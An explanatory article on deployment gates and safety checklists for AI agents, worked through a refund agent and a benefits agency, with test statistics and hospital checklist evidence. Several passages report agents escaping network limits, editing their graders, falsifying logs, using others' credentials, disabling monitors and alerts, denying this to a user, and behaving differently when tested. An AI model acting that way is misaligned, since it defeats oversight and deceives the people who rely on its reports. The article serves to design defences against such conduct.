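# Deployment gates for AI systems: how a checklist can stop an unsafe release, and when it is only a formality

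## What is a deployment gate, and what does a checklist add to it?

A deployment gate is a decision point that an AI system may not pass until it meets certain conditions. The decision may be about a public release, a purchase, or the first day of use in a benefits office. A checklist is the written list of those conditions. Each item states one condition, the evidence required, and the result that counts as a pass. A gate can exist without a checklist, since a manager can refuse a release on instinct. But then people who weren't involved don't know what would have changed the decision, and the next manager may decide the opposite on the same facts.

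Gates matter to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, because the field's arguments often reach decision-makers as general claims, such as that a system should be safe or should stay under human control. Few people disagree with these claims, but nobody can use them to refuse a release because they are too general for any release to fail.

Other industries had gates long before AI companies did. Robert Cooper developed the Stage-Gate method for new products in the 1980s. Work proceeds in stages, typically five, with a gate before each one. Cooper's *The Stage‐Gate Idea to Launch System* describes a gate as a quality check combined with a decision to continue or kill the project. KTN's *Stage-Gate*, a short guide to the method, distinguishes deliverables from criteria, which are easy to confuse. A deliverable is something the team must hand over,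 such as a forecast of market growth. A criterion is the standard it must meet, such as projected growth of 6% or better. A team that forecasts 3% growth has produced the deliverable but failed the criterion. An AI checklist item that reads "the supplier has completed a bias test" contains only a deliverable, so a supplier can truthfully tick it even if the results were terrible.

In spaceflight the equivalent is the key decision point, when a project gets approval for the next phase of its life. NASA (2013) defines the Decision Authority as the responsible official who gives that approval. For each such point NASA's project rules have set out the state that the project should have reached, and the official's decision goes into a memorandum that everyone with a supporting role signs. Software engineers use the word "gate" more narrowly, for an automatic step between testing and live use.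 *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, defines a deployment gate as a function that takes test verdicts, plus a measure of how much the tests covered, and returns one of three answers: deploy, block or manual review. (An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over several steps by using tools, such as a browser or a payment system, with little human direction along the way.)

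### A condition that can fail

Suppose a shop's AI agent answers complaints and pays refunds. The requirement "The agent should handle money safely" cannot fail, because it does not specify what result would contradict it. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for turning test evidence into decisions, offers the alternative that a check on the server rejects refunds over the limit, whatever the model writes. One refund paid over the limit would disprove this. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that anyone who claims a system is safe should also state what would show it to be unsafe.

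Here is the refund condition as a complete gate, with figures invented for the illustration.

| Part of the gate | The refund agent |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The team wants to connect the agent to the live payment system |
| Condition | The payment server rejects every refund above €100, whatever the agent writes |
| Evidence | A log of 300 attempts to get a larger refund, which testers from outside the team ran on the exact version that will go live |
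| Who decides | The head of payments, by name |
| Decision rule | No payment above €100: connect. One or more: do not connect. Log missing or incomplete: do not connect |
| Waiver (permission to proceed although the condition fails) | Only the finance director, in writing, with a reason and an end date |
| What reopens the decision | A new model, a new tool, a new limit, or the passing of six months |

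If overpayments happen at a true rate *p*, testers see none in *n* independent attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *n* = 300, that probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. So 300 attempts without an overpayment are good evidence that the rate is below 1 in 100, but weak evidence that it is below 1 in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 such attempts to show. Attackers also do not choose their attempts at random. Srivastava therefore requires that a mechanism independent of the model's output enforce every limit. An engineer can read a mechanism such as a server rule line by line, which nobody can do with a neural network.

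The decision rule must be set before testing starts. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to registering medical trials, where researchers write down the pass mark in advance so that nobody can change it to fit the result. The rule must also cover missing evidence, which is where a hurried team is most likely to let a system through. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a design for chatbots that answer from a store of documents, has four outcomes (promote, manual review, block, not evaluable), and absent evidence can lead only to "manual review" or "not evaluable". *AgentAssay* likewise sends inconclusive results to manual review, on the ground that teams may reasonably accept some of them under human oversight. Both designs leave the hard cases to a person, so a reviewer who approves everything would let systems through despite missing results.

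Numeric pass marks carry a different risk. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), an agent that passes at least 95% of simulated tests may go live, one that scores between 80% and 95% needs approval from an authorised human operator, and the gate blocks anything lower. These thresholds are clear and enforceable, but if an agent scores 96%, the 4% it failed may be the tests that involved money. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) points to aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, where failure in any one critical category is enough for a refusal, and reserves weighted averages for low-risk administrative uses. The *AGO* design similarly lets certain findings, such as leaked personal data, block a release whatever the other scores are. This seems the better rule for any system that can do serious harm, since an average lets high marks for politeness offset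 failures in handling payments.

Evidence can also become outdated when the system changes. Srivastava proposes recording the exact configuration each piece of evidence applies to, its expiry date and what it depends on, so that a change invalidates only the evidence it affects. Replacing the shop's payment server would invalidate the server test, but rewriting the agent's greeting might not. NASA's decision memorandum similarly records how far plans may change without new approval. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether his method improves decisions.

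### What people mistake for a gate

*AI Deployment Authorisation* distinguishes evidence, which establishes what people know about a system, from the separate mechanism needed to turn that knowledge into a decision to permit or prohibit deployment. Much of the paperwork around AI is evidence of this kind.

A statement of principles is the furthest from a gate because it has no pass mark. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) cites earlier research that found broad agreement across AI ethics guidelines on values such as fairness and transparency, but persistent difficulty in putting them into practice. The writer of a checklist can still use principles to decide where to look for conditions.

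A benchmark, a standard set of test tasks with a score, does produce a number, but usually a number about a model, whereas the decision concerns a model with its tools, permissions and safeguards. Srivastava sets this out as an identity for the expected loss from failures of a configured system *A*:

E[loss | *A*] = P(failure | *A*) × P(harm | failure, *A*) × E[severity | harm, failure, *A*]

A benchmark mainly helps estimate the first factor. Suppose two refund agents each make a mistaken payment in 1% of requests, and the average mistake is €80. Their benchmark scores are identical, but the expected loss per request is €0.80 for an agent with nothing to catch its mistakes and €0.08 for one with a check that stops nine in ten of them. The identity also leaves out harm that occurs without any failure, such as when a customer misuses an agent that works as designed, so even a complete set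 of these three figures would not be enough to make the decision.

An audit is an examination by someone other than the people who did the work, and it produces a report. Rosenbacke and colleagues use this point to criticize the plan of some AI companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. They note that bank supervisors have funding the bank does not control, a known series of escalating steps, and the power to act at the last step, for instance by freezing a product. An evaluator who has an employee's access and the right to publish has none of these, and so is still an auditor.

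An impact assessment sets out whom a system might affect and how. Legara and colleagues describe two projects in a large public school system whose internal process required both an impact assessment and authorisation before wider rollout. One project estimated young children's body measurements from photographs, to help staff refer those who might need care; the other analysed recordings of children reading aloud for early signs of learning difficulty. Both were technically promising, but neither had moved beyond a limited pilot by the time of the paper. Before the speech system could be used more widely, reviewers required limits on who could see a child's risk score, a comparison with existing screening practice, and a formal route for referring children to qualified staff. These conditions kept the system in a pilot, whereas an assessment alone could have described the danger of labelling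 a child without changing anything.

The same cases show why a gate may need more outcomes than pass or fail. Legara and colleagues distinguish deficits that block deployment, deficits that limit its scope, and deficits that call only for monitoring. Unresolved doubts about whether sharing pupils' data is legal might block deployment, while a shortage of trained operators might still allow a small pilot with tighter safeguards. Legara and colleagues set no universal cut-offs, and two projects in one school system would be too little evidence for any.

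A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It can be the best evidence presented at a gate, but someone still needs the power to read the argument and reject it. The next section explains how people build safety cases.

The safety frameworks that AI companies publish come closest to deployment gates, because they set out which safeguards a model requires once it has certain capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded how well these frameworks specified safeguards against misuse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored highest, at 40% each. No company offered proof that its safeguards met its own thresholds. Only OpenAI and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, described any outside verification, and both kept it optional. In late 2025, readers could therefore learn what a company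 intended to do but had little means of checking whether its safeguards would work.

### Where gates stand, and who holds them

The earliest gate in a system's life comes before training. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an independent supervisor be able to halt a training run above a stated amount of computing power, which is the only stop that prevents a dangerous model from existing. The next gates come at internal deployment, when the company that built the model uses it before or without releasing it publicly, and at public release. A buyer can set a gate at purchase, and an institution can set another at the start of use, with conditions that concern its own staff and legal position as much as the product. Every later update could also have a gate, since the updated system differs slightly from the one that was approved.

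Where a gate sits in the development process can matter more than how strict it is. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A gate at public release cannot prevent incidents during training and testing, however demanding its checklist. The simulation gate with the 95% pass mark applies in live use and is switched off in development and staging environments. That is sensible for an office assistant, but it would not guard against a model breaking out of its test environment.

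Four groups use gates, and their powers differ. Outside evaluators can examine a system and warn about it, but in most AI companies today they cannot stop it. Buyers can refuse to sign, accept or pay, and Rosenbacke and colleagues urge governments not to buy from suppliers who cannot name the person able to stop their system. A company's safety team can withhold its sign-off, but the effect depends on the company's rules and leadership. Only regulators can forbid deployment, where the law lets them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades the capacity to control AI deployment, has one indicator for approval, licensing or filing requirements and another for whether an authority has begun to suspend, withdraw or restrict a system since 2024. It is right to separate them, because having a power and using it are different evidence about a gate. The section "When do checklists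 and gates work, and when do they become a formality?" covers the tests that distinguish a working gate from a formality.

### The alignment terms that conditions rely on

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, define alignment as the degree to which a system's objectives, behaviour and outputs fit the goals, ethical constraints and rules that its human commanders set. They write about military systems, but the definition also applies to other systems if "commanders" is replaced with "operators". Browne and Bailey make alignment one of five criteria that work like gates before a system enters service. They concede that complete assurance is probably impossible, so they set a threshold under which a system passes if extensive testing shows no violation of certain constraints. How strict the gate is therefore depends mostly on which constraints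 are chosen and how much testing counts as extensive.

A recurring constraint on agents is that they must stay within their authorised scope, which is the set of actions, data and systems they have permission to use for a task. Browne and Bailey give the example of a loitering munition, a weapon that circles before it strikes. It must not strike inside no-strike zones or search for targets outside its authorisation. The refund limit is a more ordinary example of the same constraint.

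Reward hacking means scoring well on a task's measure without doing the task as its designers intended. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, agents in the 2026 tests at OpenAI altered the scorer that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. Evidence for a checklist should therefore not come from any record that the system under test can edit.

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, which may be a person or another AI system, can read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It can be low even when the reasoning is in plain English, because the written steps may leave out what caused the behaviour.

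Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can now tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. This weakens every condition of the form "no violation in testing", including Browne and Bailey's threshold. It weakens the server check on refunds much less, because that check does not depend on the model behaving well.

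### Release, update and retraction criteria for agents

International documents are beginning to include conditions for deploying agents. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which came out of a May 2026 meeting of researchers, companies and government institutes, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. One of the report's ten principles is "validated deployment". Under this principle, the criteria for deploying an agent should depend on how autonomously it acts, how sensitive its field of work is, and how capable it is. They should cover release, update and retraction, which means taking the agent out of use.

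The principle also divides the work among three groups. Developers of agents build the test environments and grading methods. Organisations that use agents set the criteria, including how much autonomy to grant and when to increase or reduce it. Outside evaluators independently check whether an agent meets those criteria in realistic, changing environments. In the shop, the agent might at first only propose refunds to a human clerk, later pay refunds of up to €20 by itself, and go back to proposing them if an overpayment gets through.

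The Consensus is a statement by scientists about research priorities, so the principle includes no numbers and gives nobody the right to refuse a release. Its most useful addition to a checklist is retraction. An agent that keeps a memory between sessions can drift from the behaviour its testers saw, even if nobody has shipped an update and no date on the checklist has passed. A gate applied only to new versions would miss this. The shop would also need a trigger based on live monitoring, such as a set number of blocked over-limit refunds in a week, and someone with the authority to disconnect the agent when the count reaches that number.

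## How does an argument about alignment become a request that can be refused or met?

Suppose a public agency handles 100,000 benefit claims a month and wants to buy an AI agent that reads claims, opens case files and drafts decisions for a caseworker to sign or change. Someone on the buying team has read that AI systems can mislead the people they work for, and proposes the requirement "The agent must be honest." Every vendor will agree to that, so the team has to work through six steps to turn it into a request that a vendor can fail to meet.

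1. State the general claim. An agent should not mislead the people who rely on its work.
2. Name a concrete failure. The agent writes in a case file that it checked the claimant's income with the tax office, when it did not.
3. Work out what someone would observe if this happened. The file contains a note of the check, but the tax office's log contains no matching query.
4. Choose the evidence to request. The agency compares every such note from 3,000 test claims with the tax office's log, which the agent cannot edit.
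5. Fix the passing result. Every note has a matching query.
6. Write the decision rule before the test. If one note has no match, or the log is missing, the agent gets no access to live claims.

The failure in this example is realistic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes audits in which models made up replacement records without telling the user.

The claim loses most of its meaning when it is turned into a concrete failure. An agent can mislead a caseworker in many ways, and this item catches only one of them. The team should therefore list several failures for each claim and keep those that would do the most harm.

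Working out what to observe is harder for agents than for ordinary software, where a tester compares the output with an expected output. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) explains why this comparison does not work well for agents. Several different answers may be acceptable, and the same input can produce a different answer on each run. Many failures also appear only in the trajectory, the record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and their results. In the tax example, the drafted decision might be correct even though the trajectory contains a failure. One solution is to test a property that must hold whatever the agent answers, such as "every check noted in the file took place".

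A buyer also can't assume that the vendor already has this evidence. Huo and colleagues cite research on open-source agent projects that found only 7–8% of tests concerned security, privacy, performance or similar requirements. They add that the field has no accepted standard for when a set of tests is sufficient.

### How a safety case organises the items

A safety case can include the reasons for choosing its items, which a checklist leaves out. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that a safety case covers only one context. One written for a chatbot therefore provides little evidence that the same model is safe with access to benefit files.

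The basic parts of a safety case are claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that someone could dispute. Evidence, such as test results, supports the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines an argument as the rule that connects what people know or assume to the claim.

The agency's main claim might be that drafting with the agent causes no more wrongful refusals than drafting by hand. This claim rests on two smaller ones: that the agent rarely drafts a wrongful refusal, and that caseworkers catch most of those it does draft. If 2% of drafts are wrongful refusals, 200 reach claimants each month when caseworkers miss one in ten of them, and 1,000 when they miss half.

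*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adds two parts, warrants and defeaters, in a worked safety case for a coding agent. A warrant states what a step in the argument depends on. In the agency's argument, the step depends on caseworkers having time to read the drafts. A defeater is something that would undo a claim, such as a discovery that caseworkers approve most drafts within twenty seconds. Defeaters are a good source of checklist items because each one already describes a failure. To test for this one, the agency could slip wrong drafts into the caseworkers' queue and count how many they catch.

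The coding-agent case also shows why a safety case must name the decision it supports. Its reader has to decide whether to fund more work, so the case argues only that deployment could be justified later, once the developers have built the specified controls and shown that they work. An agency would be wrong to treat it as approval for live use.

Some safety cases use an inability argument, which holds that a system could not cause a certain harm even if it tried. For the most advanced models, this argument tends to stop holding as their capabilities grow. A buyer can make a more durable version by relying on limits to the system's permissions. If the benefits agent has no login for the payment system, the agency needs to check the agent's logins and network access, but can skip thousands of tests of how it would behave with money.

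### What OpenAI asks for before it continues training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies this approach to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and graders reward successful attempts. OpenAI says structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

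The documentation has to cover how training shapes the model's behaviour, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors it. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that another team member then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the safety case and estimating the risk separately, and that the training team must respond. A research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the result, and each can veto the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also lists several technical requests, including that automated graders not see a model's chain of thought. If graders penalised suspicious reasoning, the model could learn to hide it.

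These requests differ in how easily a training run could fail them.

| What OpenAI asks for | How a reviewer could catch a failure |
|---|---|
| A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time | Send a test alert, leave it unanswered and see whether the run pauses |
| Each senior reviewer can veto the run | Look for a missing approval, though this does not show whether the reviewer had good reasons |
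| A team member writes a dissent and the training team replies | Look for a missing document; a feeble dissent would still pass |
| Nobody can alter the stored transcripts of agents' activity | Try to alter one |
| Graders cannot see the chain of thought | Inspect what the grader receives |
| A threshold blocks models that recognise tests too often | Compare the measured rate with the threshold, once someone has written down a figure |
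| Monitoring has high recall, meaning that it catches most misbehaviour | Plant known violations and count the misses, once someone has said how many are too many |
| Teams repeatedly attack the sandbox (the closed test environment) and repair it | Nothing fails until someone says which findings stop the run |

The automatic pause is the best of these as a gate condition because inaction leads to a stop. OpenAI already had a similar rule with a time limit. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so nobody has to prove that the model misbehaved. The company estimated that its monitoring added 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

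OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to outside customers. The Indian Express notes that the September guidelines cover only training. The benefits agency could borrow their form, but a vendor that followed all of them would still have provided no evidence about an agent that reads benefit claims.

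### How many clean runs are enough?

Several of the agency's items will require test runs without a failure, so the team needs to know how many to ask for. If testers make *n* independent runs and see no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is:

*p*ₘₐₓ = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

This is the refund agent's formula solved for *p*, with the chance of a clean result set at 5%. A bound of 1 in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 clean runs. If one run fails, testers need about 4,740 runs in total to reach the same bound, because they must now solve for the chance of seeing either no failure or one:

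(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1) = 0.05

The table shows how often each of four possible tests would pass an agent that fails once in 1,000 runs, which the agency wants to refuse, and one that fails once in 10,000, which it would gladly accept.

| Test runs | Failures allowed | Passes an agent that fails 1 in 1,000 | Passes an agent that fails 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 74% | 97% |
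| 3,000 | 0 | 5% | 74% |
| 4,740 | 1 | 5% | 92% |
| 6,300 | 2 | 5% | 97% |

The worse agent would complete a 300-run test without a failure about 74% of the time. In a month of 100,000 cases, it would fail about 100 times.

The 3,000-run test protects the agency but rejects the better agent about one time in four. Longer tests that allow a failure or two protect the agency equally well and are fairer to good vendors. But the agency must choose the test in advance. If testers plan 3,000 runs, see one failure and only then extend the test to 4,740, the worse agent's chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Letting a vendor retake a failed test with an unchanged agent is even worse. With two attempts at the 300-run test, the worse agent passes about 93% of the time.

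The runs must also be independent. A vendor might reach 3,000 by running 30 invented claims 100 times each, and if the agent handles one of these claims correctly, it will probably do so again. A standard correction from survey statistics gives the effective number of runs as

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of runs per claim and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same claim. With *m* = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 runs are worth about 275. The agency should therefore ask for 3,000 different claims. Even then, the bound applies only to claims like those in the test, so a change in the benefit rules could make it worthless overnight.

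### Staying within authorised scope

People who give instructions leave most limits unsaid. An agent rewarded in training for finishing tasks may use whatever it can reach to finish them. OpenAI reports that its audits found models using other people's credentials to complete tasks and removing validation checks that blocked their progress. In the benefits agency, if a claimant's proof of rent were missing, the agent might open the landlord's own benefit file to confirm the address. This would help the claimant but breach the landlord's privacy.

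A weak wording is "The agent operates within its authorised permissions." If the vendor has set up the agent with access to every file, opening the landlord's file complies. A stronger wording fixes the limits for each claim:

> In 3,000 different test claims, the agency's access log shows that the agent opened only the file for the claim it was handling and used only the tools on the attached list. An attempt to do more counts as a failure even if it is blocked. If there is a single failure or a gap in the log, the agent gets no access to live claims.

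The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, criticises OpenAI's guidelines for not counting blocked attempts at misbehaviour as incidents. He is right that attempts matter. A control that blocks the agent protects the landlord today, but the attempt shows what the agent may do when a control fails. Vendors could fairly object that a mistyped file number is also a blocked attempt, so the agency should decide before the test how to treat such slips.

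### Not gaming its tests or targets

The argument about reward hacking is that every target is a stand-in for what people want, so an agent under pressure to meet the target may find a way to do so without doing what people want. Suppose the agency measures the share of claims that the agent closes within ten days. The agent could raise this figure by sending one letter to an old address and closing the claim when the claimant doesn't reply. The agency's reports would show better performance while people with valid claims went without money.

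A vendor can satisfy the checklist item "The vendor has tested the agent for reward hacking" by running a test, whatever the result. The agency can't inspect the vendor's training, so it should examine the part of the work that the target doesn't cover.

> After the agent has finished, the agency chooses 600 closed claims at random, and caseworkers who have not seen the agent's reasoning review them. If even one file contradicts the agent's reason for closing the claim, wider use is blocked.

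Here, the old address would count as a contradiction if the file also contained a newer one. The item excludes cases where a caseworker would merely have judged differently, since good caseworkers sometimes disagree. The sample is small enough that 600 clean reviews only put the upper bound on the rate of bad closures at about 0.5%, which still allows up to 500 a month. An agency that wanted a tighter bound would have to pay for more human reviews, which are expensive.

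### Behaving alike when it believes it is unobserved

An agent that behaves well only during tests could pass every other item on the list. The agency cannot observe what an agent believes, but it can change the signs that suggest a test, such as invented names, unusually tidy files or a server with "test" in its address. It can then see whether the agent behaves differently.

A vendor can sign "The agent behaves consistently in testing and in live use" without ever having made the comparison. The stronger item requires it:

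> The agent processes 3,000 claims twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once in the closest copy of the live system that the agency can build. The share of drafts that need correction must differ by less than one percentage point between the two runs, with 95% confidence. If the difference is larger or too uncertain to tell, the agent goes back for investigation.

If about 2% of drafts need correction, the margin of error on this difference is roughly 0.7 percentage points, so the test can detect a broad change in behaviour but not serious misconduct that occurs once in 10,000 claims. The agent may also recognise the realistic copy as a test.

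The wording says "in either direction" because a difference can go the unexpected way. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. The agency should still investigate such a gap, because it means that the test results do not describe live behaviour. (The section on outside evaluators covers the evidence that models recognise tests.)

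### Being open to monitoring

Nobody can test an agent in every situation it will meet, so the agency also has to catch failures as they happen. Reading the agent's chain of thought helps, but *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) warns that this method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports the warning with two indirect measures: how well models reason without writing their reasoning down, and how well they can control what they write. Various changes in training and design improve one or the other, and OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they scale. A vendor's promise that "the agent's reasoning is available for review" may therefore give less assurance with each new model.

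An agent may also interfere with the monitor itself. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two cases in OpenAI's internal engineering work. In one, a researcher told an agent not to post in Slack. The agent eventually applied this instruction to safety alerts, and a subagent working for it emptied the lists of people who received them. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody got an alert, so a rule requiring a response within 30 minutes would not have helped. In the other case, an agent and its subagent removed a monitor while copying some code, and replaced the test that required monitoring with one that required its absence. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, the agent said no.

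OpenAI now plans to require a monitoring safety case for every category of workload and to terminate automatically any that fall short. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose dividing the claim that monitoring works into smaller ones, including that monitors cover every setting in which the agent runs, that they would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control, and that people have reason to trust the monitors themselves. The agency can adapt these claims:

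> Testers place 300 known violations, of at least ten kinds, in the agent's work at times the vendor does not know. The monitor covers every process the agent starts and reports each of these violations to a named person within 30 minutes. The agent cannot use any account that can change the monitor, its tests or its list of recipients. A missed violation, or access to such an account, blocks live use.

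If the monitor misses none of the 300, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 1% for violations like these. The agency should also set a limit on false alarms. If 1% of 100,000 monthly claims triggered false alarms, staff would get 1,000 of them and might stop reading them.

### Being stopped and having its actions reversed

An agent pursuing a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't finish the task afterwards. Alignment researchers call a system "corrigible" if it lets people stop and correct it anyway. A buyer doesn't have to establish whether an agent is corrigible if the stop works without the agent's cooperation. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI built such a control into the infrastructure that runs its models, so OpenAI doesn't depend on each research project to provide its own. The control can halt further output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

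The statement "The agent includes a human override" sets no time limit and does not mention subagents. A time limit can be converted into a number of claims. If the agent works around the clock, it handles a claim about every 26 seconds, so it would reach one or two more during a 35-second delay and about 70 during a 30-minute delay.

> A named official orders the agent to stop during an unannounced drill at normal workload. The agency's logs contain no action by the agent, or by any process it started, more than 60 seconds after the order. Within one working day, staff restore the last 500 files the agent changed and list every decision that relied on them. If either part fails, the agent stays disconnected until a new drill succeeds.

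The list matters because errors spread to later work. OpenAI's guidelines contain a similar request for training. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, staff should be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model's output, for example as training data, so that they can remove its effects. Some actions can't be undone this way, such as sending someone a letter saying that their benefits have ended. The agency should leave the final step of such actions to a caseworker.

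### Testing again after a change

Good behaviour in one version of a model may not carry over to the next. According to the interview that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release, was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done and more readily went ahead without asking permission. An agency whose vendor switched to such a model overnight would be relying on test results for a different model.

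Many vendors would accept "The vendor will re-test after significant changes", because the vendor decides what is significant. The stronger wording takes that judgement away:

Every log entry records the version of the model, instructions, tools, permissions and monitor. The agency's system does not connect any combination that the agency has not approved. All the tests above must be repeated for a new model. For any other change, the agency decides in writing which tests to repeat before it approves the new combination.

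A new model has to repeat every test because nobody can inspect its internal structure and tell which of the old model's behaviors have survived. Smaller changes, like the refund agent's new greeting, may need fewer tests. The refusal to connect makes this item enforceable, since it works even if the vendor forgets to announce an update. If the model runs on the vendor's own servers, however, the check depends on the vendor reporting the model's version truthfully.

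### Can alignment be reduced to items at all?

Critics of such lists argue that the most dangerous failures will be the ones nobody wrote down. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from MIRI, a research institute that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, argues that companies can list warning signs for the worrying scenarios they think of, but the list will be incomplete. The gaps may be fatal, because a system unlike or superior to us may do things nobody could have expected. thezvi has a similar worry about OpenAI's guidelines. He would welcome their full implementation, but does not think it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence.

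A deployment gate needs only grounds for refusal, not proof of alignment. If the agent opens the landlord's file, the agency can refuse to deploy it without defining alignment or listing every other way an agent can go wrong. A pass means only that the agency did not find these particular grounds.

The logic is sound, but a gate also opens when the agent passes, and people will then tend to treat the agent as safe. How much a pass should reassure them depends on what they were worried about. Suppose the buying team thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent fails once in 1,000 claims, and otherwise expects it to fail once in 10,000. A clean 3,000-run test reduces that 10% to less than 1%. Now suppose the team instead thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent recognises tests and misbehaves only outside them. Such an agent would always pass, while one that fails once in 10,000 claims would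 pass only 74% of the time, so a clean result would raise the team's suspicion from 10% to about 13%.

Whether the reply is good enough therefore depends on how much harm an undetected failure could do. In the benefits agency, caseworkers sign the decisions, claimants can appeal, and the agency can pay what it owes. These protections limit the damage from failures the checklist doesn't cover, so a list of grounds for refusal is a reasonable basis for going ahead. When a company trains a frontier model, the damage may be unlimited. MIRI wants decision-makers to estimate the total risk of an approach and halt it if that risk exceeds the expected benefits. That is the right standard for frontier training, and passing checklist items, however many, doesn't provide that estimate.

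### Arguments that resist translation

Some arguments about alignment get stuck partway through the six steps. The claim that an agent should act in the public interest gets stuck at the search for an observation, because even caseworkers disagree about when hardship justifies an exception, and a test can't settle that. The agency has to make a policy first, and can then test whether the agent follows it.

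Other arguments concern effects that build up slowly or across many institutions. Caseworkers who sign drafts all day may lose the skill to decide a claim without one. An agency could detect part of this decline by planting wrong drafts in their queue. But even if every agency's gate worked perfectly, society as a whole could still gradually hand too many decisions to machines.

The hardest argument to turn into a request is that a model may deliberately behave well until it has an opportunity to do otherwise. Until then, it behaves just as an aligned model would, so a behavioural test can't tell the two apart. The remaining evidence lies in how the developer trained the model and in the model's reasoning. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists four claims of this kind that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, is to assess at OpenAI: training did not reward subversion,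 strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it in internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are better than a general assurance because each could turn out to be false. But the benefits agency can't check them itself, because the company that built the model holds the evidence. It can ask whether an independent evaluator has examined them, and it can refuse to give the AI agent any power whose misuse a caseworker could not undo.

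## When do checklists and gates work, and when do they become a formality?

The benefits agency's checklist could be well worded and still fail to stop an unsafe release, if staff tick the items without checking them or nobody dares to refuse approval. The best figures on whether checklists change anything come from hospitals, many of which counted deaths or infections before and after introducing one.

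### Surgery: eight hospitals, then 101

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Most are mundane, such as confirming the patient's identity and checking that the sponge count is complete.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

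The study had no control group because the researchers thought that if they assigned the checklist to some operating rooms at random, staff would carry the new habits into the others. Anything else that improved during that year could have contributed to the result, as could the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to work more carefully when they know they are being studied. Complications fell whether or not an observer was in the room, but hospital staff still knew they were part of a study.

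Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57% overall. But complications also fell at two hospitals where that share did not rise. At one, it stayed at 94% while complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. At the other, it slipped from 67% to 64%. Either the checklist worked through something the researchers couldn't measure, such as the team briefings, or part of the improvement had another cause. The results at a third hospital are much easier to explain by the safety steps themselves. Proper use of antibiotics there rose from 30% to 96% of patients, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%.

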